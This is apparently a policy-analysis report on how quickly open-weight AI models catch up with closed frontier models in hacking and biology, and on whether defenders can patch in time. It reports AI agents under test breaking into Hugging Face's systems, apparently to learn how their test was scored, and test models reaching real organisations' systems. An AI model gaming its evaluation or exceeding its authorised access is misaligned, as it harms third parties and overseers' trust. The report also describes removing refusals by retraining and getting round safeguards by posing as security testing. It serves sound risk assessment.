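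GLM-5.3 provides a better check. It is six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index, at the short end of Amodei's range. Epoch also found that it could use public fixes for security flaws in Firefox to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Each attack needs only one click from the victim. Building such an attack is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where to look. But the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update, so the attack could work against anyone who hasn't yet updated.

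We can also use the lag estimates to predict when an open model should match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its partners in April 2026.

| Assumed lag | Where the figure comes from | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Low end of the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 range | August 2026 |
| 6 to 7 months | Epoch's cyber index | October to November 2026 |
| 10 months | High end of the institute's 2025 range, and of the estimates from private benchmarks | February 2027 |

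The earliest date was about right on one test. GLM-5.3 came out in August and nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Anthropic and Lambert, who disagree about the danger of open models, both judged that it had roughly reached Mythos's level. Epoch's broader cyber index doesn't support that judgement, because it puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute warns that its result is "not predictive" of such a catch-up, and the same caution applies here. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models that all came out before the April jump in cyber ability, so we can't infer from their lag how long it takes to reproduce that jump.

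The closest precedent may be o1-preview, which was also a large advance over earlier closed models. The three tests suggest different lags before open models matched it. If open models took as long to match Mythos Preview, they would do so in August 2026, around the end of 2026, or after March 2027, depending on the test. Early evidence will tend to favour the shorter estimates, because nobody can observe a ten-month lag behind an April model until February 2027. A broad match on cyber tests by November 2026 would suggest that the lag had held steady through the April jump. If there is no such match by March 2027, the lag at that level will be longer than any of the 2026 estimates.

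## Whether tests of frontier models set a ceiling for altered open models

Most estimates of the lag come from tests of open models as their developers released them, so they don't show whether someone could alter an open model to do more than the closed models that have already been tested.

Suppose the best closed model breaks into 60 percent of the company networks in a test, and an open model released four months later breaks into 40 percent. If 60 percent is a ceiling, no amount of work on the open model will get it past 60. Four things could break the ceiling or make it matter less:

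- Somebody trains the open model further in one harmful field, such as hacking.
- Somebody builds better software around it than the evaluators used.
- The open model costs so little to run that an attacker can try thousands of times and needs to succeed only once.
- The open model never refuses, while the closed model turns down most of what a criminal asks.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

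OpenAI measured the effect of retraining before it published the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how they tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. The work had three parts:

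1. To remove refusals, they used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for the answers its trainers want. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general tests such as GPQA.
2. For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it answered specialist questions. Some of these asked it to find mistakes in laboratory protocols.
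3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, with a command line and a web browser, and blocked the sites that held solutions.

They compared the results with o3, an OpenAI closed model, and in biology also with open models from other developers.

| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the best, often by little |
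| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Five cyber ranges | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

The retrained model stayed below the frontier models' scores in hacking but nearly matched them in biology. Most of its gain in biology came from no longer refusing requests and from having a web browser. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version beat the experts' score of about 20 percent. The retrained version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

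Neither change helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused those tasks, and the retrained model didn't try the browser in 74 percent of its attempts. Its score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses: giving up too early, wasting time on slow commands or misusing its tools. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for this kind of work, so training on a few hundred hacking challenges added little.

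This suggests that narrow training improves a model least on tasks that require general competence over many steps. It can improve a self-contained skill much more, as the UK AI Security Institute found with persuasion.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their scaffolds were simple, and their training data was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Another of their comparisons suggests that this might not have helped much, since o4-mini, which was trained without the extra filtering, did about as well in biology as gpt-oss.

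The comparison with other open models underestimates what an attacker could get from DeepSeek or Kimi, because OpenAI retrained only gpt-oss. OpenAI was also deciding whether to release gpt-oss, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer.

### What has changed since 2025

In 2025, "no better than o3" was a reassuring result because o3 was below OpenAI's High level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. But o3 wasn't the frontier in biology even then, because OpenAI was already treating another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High. By August 2026, OpenAI was delaying Astra because of its critical hacking abilities. An open model could now be well below the closed frontier and still be far more dangerous than o3.

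The general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back have also shrunk. According to the joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment, Kimi K3, which the testers had not retrained, finished "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. OpenAI's study used different ranges, so comparing the two results gives only a rough measure of progress, but in 2025 neither gpt-oss nor o3 could finish even the four that OpenAI rated easy.

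It is unclear whether retraining would now add more or less than it did with gpt-oss. A model that can already sustain a long attack may make better use of extra hacking skill. But its developer may have taught it most of that skill before release, leaving an attacker less to add. Neither the gpt-oss results nor Anthropic's modified copy of GLM-5.3 can settle this. Anthropic used a much stronger model but repeated only the first part of OpenAI's work, the removal of refusals.

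An unaltered open model may have passed the ceiling on one test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 had the highest CyberGym score of any model in Z.ai's own tests. It still trailed closed models at building working attacks, so evaluators have to check the ceiling separately for each ability.

Because of the result, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios. Users could still remove any refusals that Z.ai trained into the model in that time.

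Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only against existing open models. If every new open model is 3 points better than the last, no single improvement looks large, but after ten releases open models have gained 30 points. They recommend also assessing a model's absolute level of danger. The same caution applies to a ceiling set by closed models, since that ceiling rises with every closed release.

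### Better software around the model

The scaffold can change a model's score more than several months of progress can. OpenAI published a score of 62.4 percent for gpt-oss-120b on a software engineering test, but the model scored 26 percent on the test's official leaderboard, which uses an open-source scaffold. The UK AI Security Institute gained nearly ten points from two weeks of work on a scaffold, which is probably closer to what a competent attacker could add to a reasonable starting point.

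A gain of that size would move an open model past some closed models but not the best. On CAISI's hacking challenges, GLM-5.2 solved 39 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 48 percent and GPT-5.5 71 percent. Ten more points would put GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.8 and still far behind GPT-5.5. This calculation is only an illustration, because the institute measured its gain with a different model on different tasks.

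Better software helps closed models too, so the ceiling includes that advantage if evaluators test a closed model with the best scaffold available. The ceiling no longer holds when attackers have better software than the evaluators had, which becomes more likely as time passes after a test.

In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the security researcher Niels Provos argues that the ability to find serious flaws depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. He reports that a workflow built on his own framework reproduced some of the discoveries that had drawn attention to frontier models and found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. He ran it with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and with the open-weight GLM 5.1, which is older than any GLM model that CAISI found close to the frontier.

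A test by Semgrep suggests the opposite. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and open models the files containing two flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The models had various tools and ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. None found either flaw, and most attempts still failed after the researchers pointed to the right function.

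Both results can be right. Semgrep used a general programming tool and asked the models to find vulnerabilities, whereas Provos had designed his workflow for finding them. One of Semgrep's two flaws, in the operating system OpenBSD, is also Provos's example of a famous frontier discovery. Someone reproducing a published discovery knows there is something to find, which may influence how they set up the search. The new flaws are therefore better evidence for Provos's claim than the reproduced ones. Provos also has a reason to stress the value of software, since he built the framework.

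Even good software needs a capable model. When Provos tried a smaller distilled model, it couldn't run the workflow.

### Missing refusals

CAISI's July report shows how much refusals depend on the way a request is presented. In one test, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage. The model refused most of them, and publicly known jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. Another test gave it ten tasks that required building a working attack on a known flaw but stated no criminal purpose. It never refused, although each task allowed up to 300 messages in which it could have stopped.

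SaferAI got a similar result. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks or its biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored the answers for compliance and detail but didn't check whether they were correct. The Combating Terrorism Center defines uplift as what a model gives a person beyond what they could put together from public sources. On that definition, a wrong answer about a pathogen provides no uplift, so high compliance makes a model more dangerous only if its answers are also correct.

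CAISI didn't test any models with their refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Removing refusals would make little difference on the attack-building tasks, because GLM-5.2 refused none of them. It could matter more for the openly malicious requests and for biology. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 likewise found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal who only wanted help with hacking might not need an altered version.

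If evaluators switch off a closed model's safeguards before measuring it, an altered open model won't exceed the measured ceiling merely because its refusals have been removed. Wallace and colleagues did this for biology by testing a version of o3 that rarely refused. CAISI switched off only the outer filters and left the trained refusals in place, so a model that refused some tasks may have scored below its actual capability.

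Refusals lower the ceiling on what a criminal can do with a closed model, so a less capable open model can be more useful to them. Suppose a closed model can complete 60 percent of a set of attacks but refuses nine requests in ten, while an open model can complete 40 percent and never refuses. Out of 100 requests, the closed model completes 6 attacks and the open one completes 40. A skilled person might get past the refusals, and the closed model would then complete more attacks than the open one.

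### How many attempts a budget buys

Open models also let attackers try more often, because each attempt costs less. In its comparison of open and closed models, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised rates. Actual costs may differ with other hosts.

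If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table applies this to a budget of $850. The success rates are invented, to show how the result depends on them.

| Model | Attempts for $850 | If 10% succeed | If 1% succeed | If 0.1% succeed | If none can succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
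| GLM-5.2 | 18 | 85% | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 714 | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 51% | 0% |

A cheap model can therefore succeed much less often per attempt and still be as useful as an expensive one. If Opus succeeded in one run out of ten, $850 worth of runs would give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. DeepSeek V4 Pro would match that for the same money if it succeeded in only one run out of about 680. But the last column shows that more attempts don't help with a task the model can't do.

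Kimi K3 finished the simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. If K3's true success rate is 10 percent, 22 attempts would give it a 90 percent chance of finishing at least once. A closed model with a 70 percent success rate needs two attempts for about the same chance. K3 can therefore make up for a large difference in reliability with repeated attempts.

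On ExploitBench, K3 reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target, on none of the 41 tasks. The most cyber-capable models reached it on 20 of 41 on average. An attacker might pay to run K3 a thousand times on such a task and never succeed. But 41 attempts are too few to be sure of that, because a model with an average success rate of 7 percent would still fail all of them about one time in twenty.

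Real attempts usually aren't independent. A model that makes a mistake about a program will often repeat it. Wallace and colleagues allowed for this by replacing n in the formula with nᵅ, where α measures how much new attempts differ from old ones. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be worth 10 independent ones. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional hacking challenges.

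That estimate assumes that the model can eventually solve every challenge, because the formula behind it always approaches 100 percent as the number of attempts grows. If some challenges are beyond the model, 367 attempts won't be enough, and perhaps no number will.

Repetition is also much easier in some kinds of attack than others. Someone searching a copy of open-source code for flaws can fail hundreds of times unnoticed. On a live company network, failed attempts can set off alarms, and Wallace and colleagues think that needing hundreds of attempts would probably deter attackers who want to stay hidden. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3's chances after 22 attempts on a real network would be lower than calculated.

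On easy tasks, a cheap model has an advantage even without retries. The UK AI Security Institute also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. For an attack that both models can carry out reliably, an attacker could hit about 45 targets with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

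These costs are likely to keep falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software tests has dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, an $85 run would cost between $8.50 and $17 a year later. A frontier test may still be accurate about what one attempt can achieve after that year, but an attacker could afford 5 to 10 times as many attempts on the same budget.

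### The hardware an attacker needs

Prices per attempt assume that somebody else owns the chips. Running the largest open models privately takes far more equipment than most people have. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'*. A top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes

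1,560 ÷ 32 ≈ 49 cards.

Forty-eight cards at just under $2,500 each would cost about $120,000, not counting the computers to connect them or the extra memory a model needs while it runs. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so it would need 24 cards at one byte per parameter. It uses only 40 billion parameters for each token, which reduces computation, but the rest must be available in case the next token needs them. Part of a model can be kept in slower, cheaper memory, but the model then answers much more slowly.

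A state or a well-funded criminal group could afford this. A group that can't may be able to rent chips or buy access to a model with its safeguards removed, but either option leaves it dependent on a company that can close its account. Attackers no longer face that constraint when a model of the same ability can run on a graphics card at home.

There is therefore a second lag, between the closed frontier and consumer hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. This lag is measured from the closed frontier, so it already includes the time that open models of any size take to catch up, and we shouldn't add the two lags.

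Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer. Its comparison covered science questions, general knowledge and people's preferences between chatbots, among other measures, but not hacking over many steps. Provos's experience with the distilled model suggests that small models do worse at that kind of work.

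One forecast from 2026 implies a longer wait. At a conference run by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and he called that prediction conservative. He meant a new, more efficient model, since GLM-5.2 itself is too large for the card. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025, so Osman's date implies a lag of about two years behind the closed frontier.

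Claude Mythos Preview dates from April 2026. If Epoch's range holds, a model of similar general ability could run on a gaming graphics card sometime between October 2026 and April 2027. With a two-year lag, that would happen in April 2028.

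## Whether defenders can use the months of lead

Defenders have months before attackers can run a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, but that lead protects people only if defenders use it to fix weaknesses. In software, someone has to find a flaw, write a fix, ship it in an update and get users to install it. Until a user installs the update, an attacker can still exploit the flaw on that user's machine.

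### How long a repair takes

Defenders can find flaws very quickly with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that most of the companies with early access each found hundreds of serious flaws in their software within a month, and that a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for releasing and installing fixes in two products that update quickly. Firefox releases a fix a median of 19 days after it appears in the browser's public code. Microsoft's automatic update service forces a device to restart 11 days after an update comes out.

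Many repairs take much longer. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes the flaws researchers discover on to software companies. The paper's averages imply that before large American technology firms had Mythos Preview, they typically took about 109 days to ship a fix after a report. They fixed only 28 percent of the reported flaws within 90 days.

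| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | A month for hundreds of flaws | Weeks of expert work for one flaw |
| Write the fix | 14 days | 109 days, including shipping |
| Ship the fix | 19 days | Included above |
| Install it | 11 days | Many weeks or months |

The fast case takes about 74 days, which fits easily into a lag of 4 to 10 months. If installation takes 60 days in the slow case, the repair takes 109 + 60 = 169 days after somebody finds the flaw, or about five and a half months, which is too long for a four-month lag. The fast case is optimistic, because the two-week average probably leaves out flaws that nobody had fixed yet. In May, the large majority of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were still unfixed.

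Defenders also don't all start preparing at the same time. If GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview, as Anthropic and Lambert believe, the time to prepare ended when Z.ai published the model's weights in late August.

| Defender | Access to Mythos Preview | Time before GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve launch partners | By 7 April, some of them weeks earlier | Nearly 5 months or more |
| IBM | 19 May | Just over 3 months |
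| About 150 further organisations | 2 June | Just under 3 months |
| Chinese and Russian firms | None | None |

### What defenders did with early access

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they can repair their own software and open-source projects. Its launch partners include Microsoft, Apple, Google and Cisco. Mosk notes that Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use of its models and pledged another $4 million to open-source security groups. OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, gives approved defenders less restricted models. *a year to fix security*, by the blogger jyn, credits both programmes with doing "a lot of good" before open models gained the same abilities, but notes that the companies have since sold both as products.

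Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used its early access to fix far more flaws than usual. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, while Mythos Preview found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* counts 423 fixes in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Part of the increase came from Mozilla's engineers getting much better at directing the models and filtering out false alarms, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

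Mozilla thinks this could give defenders a lasting advantage. Attackers have always been able to spend months looking for one flaw that a browser's own tests had missed. If AI lets the browser's developers find every such flaw cheaply, that search is no longer worth months of effort. The argument holds only if developers find nearly all the flaws and keep checking new code as they write it.

Mosk tested whether other firms with early access also repaired more flaws. He compared the 12 launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using its models. The comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026, roughly six months before and six months after the launch. His method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more one group's results changed than the other's. It fits the equation

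log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access,

where N is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month, and access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it had the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect allows for some firms always disclosing more than others, and the month effect allows for changes that affect everyone. Mosk estimates β at 0.784, and

e^0.784 − 1 ≈ 1.19,

so access raised disclosures by about 120 percent. That amounts to about 36 extra flaws per firm per month, on top of an earlier average of 29. The largest increase was in flaws that allow serious damage.

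The estimate assumes that the two groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without the launch. Mosk tested this assumption by pretending that the launch had happened a year earlier, and he found no effect. But the Chinese firms are much smaller on average and disclose flaws under different rules. When he kept only 27 named Chinese technology firms, the estimated increase fell to about 90 percent.

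The estimate fell to about 40 percent when he used 26 large non-Chinese firms for comparison instead. This lower estimate is less certain. It ends in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June, and the shorter period probably explains part of the difference. Even compared with the Chinese firms, the increase was much smaller in the first two months than later.

People without Mythos Preview also contributed to the rise in disclosures. Disclosed finds by the firms' own teams rose from about 4 per firm per month to 32, but this explains only about a third of the increase. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from researchers who had no credited finds in 2024. Outsiders who had specialised in Glasswing firms' code moved elsewhere, and reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese companies' products. Some of the benefit therefore probably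 spread to companies outside the programme.

Finding more flaws didn't appear to slow repairs. Mosk can rule out an increase of more than about 13 percent in the time firms took to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative. But his data include only flaws that firms had fixed and disclosed, so they wouldn't show a growing backlog of unfixed ones.

Mosk also can't show that early access has reduced attacks. The share of disclosed flaws already under attack fell, but only because firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers weren't using. The number that attackers exploited stayed about the same, but it is so small that he can rule out only large changes. Most of this evidence also comes from before GLM-5.3's weights were public, so he can't use it to show how well the repairs hold up against attackers who have a similar model.

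### Why open-source repairs fall behind

Open-source projects have had much more trouble keeping up. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security researcher Patrick Garrity examined Anthropic's public record of flaws it had found in open-source software. By 2 November, Anthropic counted 37,966 possible flaws and listed 217 as fixed. Since early September, it had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws and only 15 fixes.

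The record probably misses many fixes. Garrity traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice as many as Anthropic listed as fixed, and some projects fix flaws without announcing it. But even several times as many fixes would be a small share of the total.

People have to check each report before they can fix anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that by October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws and had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them in bulk. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

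Much of this work depends on volunteers. The security team of the OpenJS Foundation, which handles vulnerability reports for JavaScript projects, stopped work from 17 September to 6 October so that people could rest. The team still published 34 vulnerabilities in September, its highest monthly total so far, according to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026). A company can assign more staff to its own code, but not to every volunteer project it relies on.

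Delay also raises the chance that somebody else will find the same flaw. Anthropic marked more than 1,600 of its findings as duplicates in the two months to November. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have repeatedly seen a second researcher find a flaw that AI had already identified. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. If honest researchers find the same flaws independently, attackers with similar tools probably can too.

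The last step, installation, has also become more work. Microsoft shipped nearly 1,100 security fixes in November 2026, compared with an average of about 100 a month the year before. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) points out that companies often have to test an update before they install it, and that many updates require them to shut systems down. A hospital can prioritize the flaws that the US government lists as already under attack, which included only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities recorded in 2026. But a flaw is listed only after it has been used in an attack, so the list doesn't help the first victims.

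### Attacks built from published fixes

A published fix shows attackers where to look, so users may have only days to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. The capability lag matters much less at this point, since a model that couldn't have discovered the flaw may still be able to exploit it.

Attackers used to need weeks to exploit a flaw after it became public. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and a study from 2020 found that 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit. Recent cases have been much faster. Digital Today reports attacks on two open-source tools, one about 20 hours and the other just under 10 hours after the flaws became public, though it doesn't say that AI carried them out.

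Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often Claude models could turn published fixes into working attacks. The table compares their results with Epoch AI's tests of GLM-5.3. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (iXBT, 2026) adds the times and the result for Chrome.

| Model | Target | Working attacks | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine | 8 | About 12 hours in all | Not reported |
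| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same 18 fixes | 2 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mythos Preview | 21 fixes to the core of Windows | 8 | Under 6 hours for the slowest | $15,700 in all |
| GLM-5.3 | Six releases of Firefox | 6 | 12 to 48 hours each | About $1,000 each |
| GLM-5.3 | Chrome | 0 | Not reported | About $100,000 in all |

The two Firefox results aren't directly comparable because Anthropic tested one component outside the browser, while Epoch's attacks worked against the whole browser and could read a victim's files. The Windows attacks let someone who already had limited access to a machine take full control of it. In every case, criminals would still have to reach their victims and avoid detection.

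Mozilla has already shortened the wait for many fixes by releasing its smaller updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. If a fix becomes public just after an update, users wait seven days for the next one. An attacker who needs two days to build an attack then has five days to use it. To stay ahead of Epoch's fastest attack, Mozilla would have to deliver each fix within 12 hours of making it public.

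GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch reported it. Firefox therefore still had at least one exploitable flaw more than six months after Mozilla first searched it with Mythos Preview. Mozilla may still be right that defenders can eventually find nearly all such flaws, but they hadn't done so before an open model caught up on this kind of task.

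The failure on Chrome suggests that some products can resist attack for longer, though a stronger model might succeed. Devices that owners can rarely update have less protection. Xiao and colleagues name medical devices and industrial control systems, which often have fixed maintenance periods or depend on the manufacturer for updates. Months of warning help protect these devices only if the owner can schedule the repair or disconnect the device from exposed networks.

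More fixes also give attackers more clues. Mosk found that publicly available attack code for Glasswing firms' products rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of disclosed flaws. The number of flaws exploited in real attacks didn't rise with it, possibly because attackers had more opportunities than they had time to use. A cheap open model could change that by doing more of the attackers' work.

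### Open models as tools for defence

Open models can help defenders who can't get or use the best closed ones. Hugging Face, for example, turned to GLM-5.2 during the July break-in. A company can run an open model on a private network and investigate an attack without sending its records to an outside developer.

Z.ai used its models to look for flaws before it published GLM-5.3's weights. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the company and Chinese security teams found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. The article describes 1,097 as medium to high severity, but Axios reports that Z.ai classed more than 1,000 as high or critical. These are Z.ai's own figures, and only 53 flaws were public when it announced the model on 14 August.

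Z.ai then waited two weeks before publishing the weights, which gave these projects a little time to prepare. Writing one fix takes about two weeks in the fast case, and shipping and installing it takes another 30 days. Z.ai would therefore have had to wait about six weeks for users to get the fix before the weights were published, even for flaws it had already found. The delay did little for projects that hadn't heard from Z.ai.

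Holding back GLM-5.3's weights also left those of GLM-5.2 publicly available. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further. In Z.ai's tests, this training raised the model's score on ExploitBench from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. A state with enough computing power and expertise could try something similar without waiting for the new weights. Most criminals couldn't, so the delay still kept the finished model from them for two weeks.

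Once the weights are public, everyone gets the tool at the same time, and Glasswing's launch partners lose their head start. A small company that never had early access gains a better way to check its own code, but it has to finish its repairs while attackers are already looking for the same flaws.

### Whether biology offers a similar window

Biology has no equivalent of a software update that repairs every copy of a product. If a closed model turns out to be able to help someone make a dangerous virus, scientists may still have to develop a treatment or vaccine, factories have to produce it, and health services have to give it to people one at a time. If Amodei is right that this takes years, a lag of 4 to 10 months is too short to finish it.

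Some protective measures, such as the DNA screening and stockpiles that Toner recommends, are faster because they don't depend on knowing which virus an attacker will use. Screening is the closest to a software fix, since a fairly small number of DNA suppliers can protect many people who do nothing themselves. But a supplier that doesn't screen leaves everyone exposed, whereas someone who doesn't update their browser mainly endangers themselves.

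Governments can also start this work before any model has the dangerous ability. If they need 18 months to set up screening and open models lag closed ones by six months, they have to start a year before the first closed model has the ability. In biology, how much useful time governments have to prepare therefore depends more on good forecasts than on the lag.

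## Which agents have done the harm so far

Until the summer of 2026, most of the serious cases on public record involved closed models that somebody had misused or that had attacked real systems during a test. Since then, investigators have linked several large hacking campaigns to open-weight models, mostly DeepSeek's. For some of the most damaging attacks, nobody has publicly identified the model.

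The table groups the best-documented cases by the kind of agent involved. Cases in which attackers combined open and closed models have their own category.

| Kind of agent | Case | Outcome | Model identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model misused | Espionage, from September 2025 | About 30 targets, a few break-ins | Claude |
| Closed model misused | Mexican government | Break-ins at nine agencies | Claude Code and GPT-4.1 |
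| Closed model misused | South Korean financial institutions, autumn 2026 | Theft of data on about 67,000 people | Claude |
| Closed model acting outside its instructions | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Break-in to production systems | OpenAI models under test |
| Closed model acting outside its instructions | Tests by Anthropic and Meta | Access to real systems, including three organisations in Anthropic's case | Anthropic and Meta models |
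| Open-weight model | Espionage by the group Vapor Panda, October 2026 | More than 200 targets, between 9 and about 140 break-ins | Mainly DeepSeek |
| Open-weight model | One hacker's automated attacks, reported in August 2026 | No break-ins | DeepSeek |
| Open and closed combined | Online shops, from September 2026 | Break-ins at more than 100 sites | Probably DeepSeek, run in Claude Code |
| Open and closed combined | Latin American finance | More than 400 targets, theft of passwords and access keys | Anthropic, SpaceX and Moonshot models |
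| Open and closed combined | Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan | Attacks on government and financial systems | DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Code |
| Criminal tool | Xanthorox, a hacking service | Sale to other criminals | Gemini and other commercial models |
| Unknown | ConnectWise customers, October 2026 | Lasting access to many organisations | None |
| Unknown | CIA and two other US agencies | Theft of data | None |
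| Unknown | European Commission | Shutdown of two staff applications | None |
| Unknown | Educational institutions in Africa and Latin America | Control of administrator accounts within four days | None |

All of these are cyber cases. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* also mentions an Anthropic report about a scientist who used Claude to plan research that could make bird flu more transmissible, though much more would have to happen before such a plan led to an outbreak.

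### Closed models

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025), the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. The hackers got past its safeguards by presenting the attacks as legitimate security testing. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims and blamed a group backed by the Chinese government. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusation "unfounded speculation".

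Another attacker got further with closed models. Check Point's *AI Has Crossed From Assistant to Operator* (2026) describes one person who broke into nine Mexican government agencies with Claude Code and used GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. The two tools ran 5,317 commands in 34 sessions.

Attackers often need little skill to get a closed model's help. Cisco Talos' *keep going bro youve got this* examines logs left behind by hackers' AI tools. Most of the hackers got help just by claiming that they owned the target or had permission to test it. Their results depended more on their own skill. One novice had a model build software for flooding websites with traffic but couldn't fix it when it broke. Skilled users built systems that could run a whole break-in unattended.

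Closed models have also attacked real systems without being asked to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test they were taking was scored. One model got in through a previously unknown flaw, according to InfoCom's *Νέα έκθεση της Check Point Research για τον τριπλό ρόλο του AI* (2026), and researchers later reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

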